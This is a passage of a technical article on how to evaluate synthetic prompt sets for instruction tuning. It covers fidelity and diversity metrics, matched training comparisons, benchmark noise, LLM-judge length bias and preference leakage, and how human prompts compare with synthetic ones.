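Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, a July paper by a different team from Self-Instruct's, split this comparison into two scores. Fidelity measures how close the generated prompts come to a reference set. Diversity measures whether they cover the reference set in the right proportions. For $n$ generated prompts with embeddings $u_i$ and reference prompts with embeddings $v_j$, the simplest version is

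$$N=\frac1n\sum_i\min_j d(u_i,v_j),\qquad \text{fidelity}=e^{-N/\kappa},\qquad \text{diversity}=e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

- $d$ is the distance between two embeddings.
- $N$ is the average distance from a generated prompt to the nearest reference prompt.
- $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance in the cheapest matching that gives every reference prompt an equal share of the generated ones.
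- $\kappa$ is the average distance between two random reference prompts.

Suppose half the reference problems are about discounts and half about speeds. Problems of the same kind are at distance 0 and problems of different kinds at distance 1, so $\kappa$ is 0.5.

| Generated problems | $N$ | $W$ | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half discounts, half speeds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine tenths discounts | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 |
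| All discounts | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Half and half, but oddly worded | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1 |

The third set needs more speed problems and the fourth needs better wording. A single similarity score would not separate these two faults.

To test whether the scores predict training results, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite problems from GSM8K's training set, which has about 7,400 problems. They made seven sets of similar size. The share of training problems used as seeds ranged from 0.1% (about seven problems, with 999 rewrites each) to 10% (with nine rewrites each). GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The reference set had one rewrite of every training problem, because using the originals would have mixed differences in writing style with differences in the kind of problem.

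Llama 3.2 1B's test accuracy after training on each set had a correlation of 0.97 with the set's diversity and −0.67 with its fidelity. With only seven sets, the correlation with fidelity could be due to chance.

This is a strong result in an easy case. The number of seeds varied a hundredfold while little else changed, so counting the seeds would probably have predicted the results too. The reference set also came from the same source as the test, and a developer working on a new kind of task has no such reference. Even a useful prompt would lower the fidelity score if the reference set had none of its kind.

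### Where diversity scores fail

Diversity scores are less reliable when the sets differ in more than one way. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 sets of 10,000 examples using various selection methods and sources. They trained Llama 3 8B on each, and later trained Qwen2.5 7B on 25 sets. They then correlated 11 existing diversity measures, and a new one called NovelSum, with the models' results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. These are five of the twelve:

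| Measure | What raises it | Correlation, Llama | Correlation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | A larger share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | A close match for every example in the source pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | More independent directions among the embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | Examples far from their cluster's centre | 0.83 | 0.76 |
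| NovelSum | Distance from near neighbours, adjusted for crowded topics | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Facility location predicted the Llama results well but barely predicted the Qwen results. The Vendi score was also clearly wrong in some cases. With Qwen, examples from Dolly had more than twice the Vendi score of a random sample from the main pool, but the model trained on them did much worse. Dolly's answers, which people wrote in 2023, may explain the gap, since a diversity score doesn't measure the quality of answers.

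NovelSum adds up the distances between examples, giving the most weight to near neighbours:

$$\text{NovelSum}=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_j}\;d(x_i,x_j)}{\text{rank}_i(j)}$$

Here $\text{rank}_i(j)$ is 1 for the nearest neighbour of example $i$, 2 for the next, and so on. The factor $\sigma_j$ is larger in crowded regions, because mathematics and coding examples often have similar embeddings even when models learn different things from them. Yang and colleagues used the Llama results to compare settings for the formula, so the 0.90 for Qwen is the better guide to the formula's accuracy.

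Diversity was a weaker predictor in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which covers 112 ways of generating examples to train safety classifiers. Adding a diversity measure to the usual quality scores made the scores more consistent, but their correlation with the classifiers' results was still at most 0.49.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, object that similarity scores don't measure how a model learns from each example. They train a small model and record the probability it assigns to each example's correct label at each step. The average over training shows how easy the example is, and the standard deviation shows how much the probability varies. Comparing these values for human and synthetic data can reveal, for instance, that the synthetic examples are nearly all easy. Their tasks have fixed labels,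 so for open-ended prompts a developer would need to replace the probability with another measure, such as rubric scores.

For now, a low diversity score justifies looking for missing tasks, but a slightly higher score is a poor reason to choose one prompt set over another.

### A fair training comparison

To compare two prompt sets fairly, a developer trains copies of the same model and changes only the prompts. The number of prompts, the teacher, the length of the answers and the number of training steps should all match.

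*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the first two matter. The researchers took the opening messages of about 454,000 real chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, had newer models answer them, and compared the resulting dataset with Magpie data. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller sets of real prompts contain the examples with the best-rated answers.

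| Prompts | Teacher | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Llama 3.1 405B | 453,055 | 6.82 |
| Real | Gemma 2 27B | 453,671 | 6.40 |
| Real | Llama 3.1 405B | 300,000 | 6.54 |
| Magpie | Llama 3.1 70B | 300,000 | 6.40 |
| Real | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 |
| Magpie | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 |
| Real | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 |
| Magpie | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 |

**Number of prompts.** The full set of real prompts beat the 300,000 Magpie prompts by 0.42 points. With 300,000 of each, the lead fell to 0.14, so about two thirds of it came from having more examples. The remaining 0.14 may be due to the larger teacher model used with the real prompts.

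Changing only the teacher for the real prompts moved the score by 0.42, as much as the original gap between the two prompt sets. The real prompts gave a score of only 4.15 with the best of the answers users received in 2023. The teacher's effect also weakens the evidence from Magpie's earlier win over WildChat, because the WildChat data still had its older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

**Answer length.** Two sets can have the same number of examples but very different amounts of text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), a synthetic set and the original training set for OLMo 2 7B each had about 930,000 examples, but the synthetic set had 850 million tokens and the original had 1.3 billion. Training on the synthetic set gave similar results except on precise instructions. The paper suggests that the set had too few such prompts, which is plausible, but the smaller amount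 of text may also have contributed.

Matching length can also be unfair, because a better prompt may need a longer answer. The comparison is worth running twice, first with the teacher answering freely and then with the total number of tokens matched. If the advantage disappears the second time, the prompts helped mainly by producing more text.

**Training steps.** Ma and colleagues made two passes over every set in batches of 512, so the largest set produced about 1,770 updates and a set of 300,000 examples produced about 1,170. Fixing the number of updates instead would make the model see each example in the smaller set more often. Only sets of equal size keep both the number of updates and the number of repetitions the same.

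### How large a gain has to be

Even a perfectly matched comparison can give a different result when repeated, because models sample their answers at random. *Olmo 3* evaluated 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations for each test. The last two columns below follow from those averages if the noise is normally distributed. A gap counts as clear if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

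| Test | Standard deviation, in points | Chance that two equal models differ by a point or more | Runs per model for a one-point gap to be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (very hard science questions) | 1.48 | 63% | 17 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 57% | 12 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 42% | 6 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.5% | 1 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.1% | 1 |

A one-point gain on GPQA or AlpacaEval from a single run is almost no evidence that one prompt set is better. To count as evidence, the gap would have to be about 4.1 points on GPQA and 3.4 on AlpacaEval.

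A one-point gain on MMLU is well above this noise, but training adds more. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports three training runs of a small Gemma 4 model with different random seeds. Their MMLU scores without reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, nearly four times Olmo 3's figure. With that much noise, two equally good prompt sets would differ by a point or more 38% of the time.

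Evaluating one trained model repeatedly does not measure how much results vary between training runs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction for published models and adds that three runs are too few for a confidence interval. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) says that when comparing pretraining data, the gain should be larger than the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The same rule works for comparing prompts.

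Noise also depends on the model and the test. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points on GPQA over five evaluation runs of Qwen3-1.7B. The commonly used Diamond version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so each question is worth about half a point. Repeating the test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the score still depends on which 198 questions the test includes.

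Lambert reports that ten runs per model were enough to get stable scores on a coding test that takes little compute. Batch size and other technical settings can also change scores, so both models need the same evaluation set-up. Evaluation used 10% to 20% of the Olmo 3 developers' compute budget while they worked out how to train the 7-billion-parameter model.

Trying many prompt sets also inflates the best score. If ten equally good sets each get one AlpacaEval run, the best will score about 1.9 points above their average by luck alone. A good safeguard is to keep some benchmarks out of all development decisions and use them only to check the result, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did.

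### Judges that favour certain answers

Repeating a test doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises research finding that judges prefer longer answers more than people do, and that reward models have a similar preference. This can distort a comparison of prompt sets, because complex prompts draw longer answers, the trained model learns to write at length, and its win rate rises even if its answers are no better.

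The size and direction of length bias depend on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges, including a Llama model, preferred answers padded with filler. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually preferred the complete one. A developer can run the same check by padding 100 answers without adding information and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version. The average answer length should also appear next to every win rate.

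Long answers can also be harder to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that four strong judges generally became less accurate as answers got longer on three of six datasets, but found no such pattern on the other three.

Judges also favour models trained on their own output or on that of related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures this bias with a score that rises the more a judge favours such a model. The average score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training data, 8.9% when another model from its family had, and 2.8% when the data came from a different family. It was still 19.3% when the model that wrote the data had been trained on the judge's output.

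Using one model as generator, teacher and judge is risky because the winning prompt set may be the one that best trains the target model to imitate the judge. Using the same teacher for both sets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some prompts bring out more of the teacher's habits than others. A judge from an unrelated model family is safer, especially alongside checkable tasks and a sample that people have rated.

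### Human against synthetic prompts

A good test of these rules is whether synthetic prompts can replace human ones. Yu and colleagues also trained on real prompts from WildChat in their chat experiment. The scores are again averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with two judges each.

| Prompts | No filter | RIP filter |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
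| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

CoT-Self-Instruct's prompts led by an average of 7.1 points without filtering and 4.0 points with it. The filtered prompts' lead ranged from 1.1 to 5.6 points across the two tests and two judges. When the model instead sampled new answers throughout training, the filtered synthetic prompts scored 67.1 and unfiltered WildChat prompts scored 63.1. Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain these average gaps, but Yu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

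The 7.1-point lead overstates the advantage of synthetic prompts, because the generator's seeds were WildChat prompts that had already passed the RIP filter. The synthetic prompts labelled "no filter" therefore benefited from filtering too. Their lead over filtered WildChat prompts is 3.2 points. Plain Self-Instruct prompts did about as well as real ones before filtering and slightly worse after it, so the advantage depends on how the generator writes the prompts.

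These results don't show that real users would prefer the resulting model. GPT-4 judged answers to benchmark prompts, and nobody measured whether the advice worked or whether users came back. Length bias may also account for part of the lead. The results also don't show that developers can do without human prompts, since the generator started from them.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that real prompts beat Magpie's by 0.59 and 0.68 points with the same teacher and the same number of examples. These gaps are far larger than the variation of about 0.1 between sampled answers, and the GPT-4 judge was unrelated to the teachers. The selection wasn't quite equal, though, because the 49,052 real prompts were the best-rated 11% of their pool.

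OLMo 2 13B was the exception among the four models they trained, scoring 6.85 with Magpie data and 6.49 with real prompts. The Magpie set included longer conversations, while the real prompts were single messages. On the first turn alone, the version trained on real prompts scored higher, 7.50 to 7.16.

Synthetic data again seemed better in the GSM8K experiment, but the comparison changed the teacher as well as the prompts. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters did better after training on one rewrite of every problem than on the human originals. GPT-5.2 had also replaced the human solutions with its own.

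The two studies of chat prompts disagree less than they seem to, because both results fit the idea that prompts based on real requests work better than prompts a model invents alone. CoT-Self-Instruct adapts real requests, while Magpie's generator writes prompts without any examples. A more direct test would compare the trained models on recent requests from real users and have those users rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

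### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely problem | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole set looks clean, but one skill gets worse | Broken prompts in a small category | Read and attempt 50 prompts from that category |
| High fidelity but low diversity | Missing or rare kinds of task | Compare the category mix with real requests |
| People easily pick out the generated prompts | Artificial wording | Rewrite a sample and repeat the blind sorting |
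| The gain disappears with a new teacher | Better answers, not better prompts | Have one teacher answer both sets |
| Win rate and answer length rise together | Length bias | Match total tokens and test the judge with padded answers |
| The winner changes when training is repeated | Noise | Train both sets with several random seeds |
| Only one judge sees a gain | A judge related to the generator or teacher | Use an unrelated judge and checkable tasks |
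| Development scores rise but held-out scores don't | Overfitting or leaked test questions | Decontaminate, then use a test that played no part in earlier decisions |
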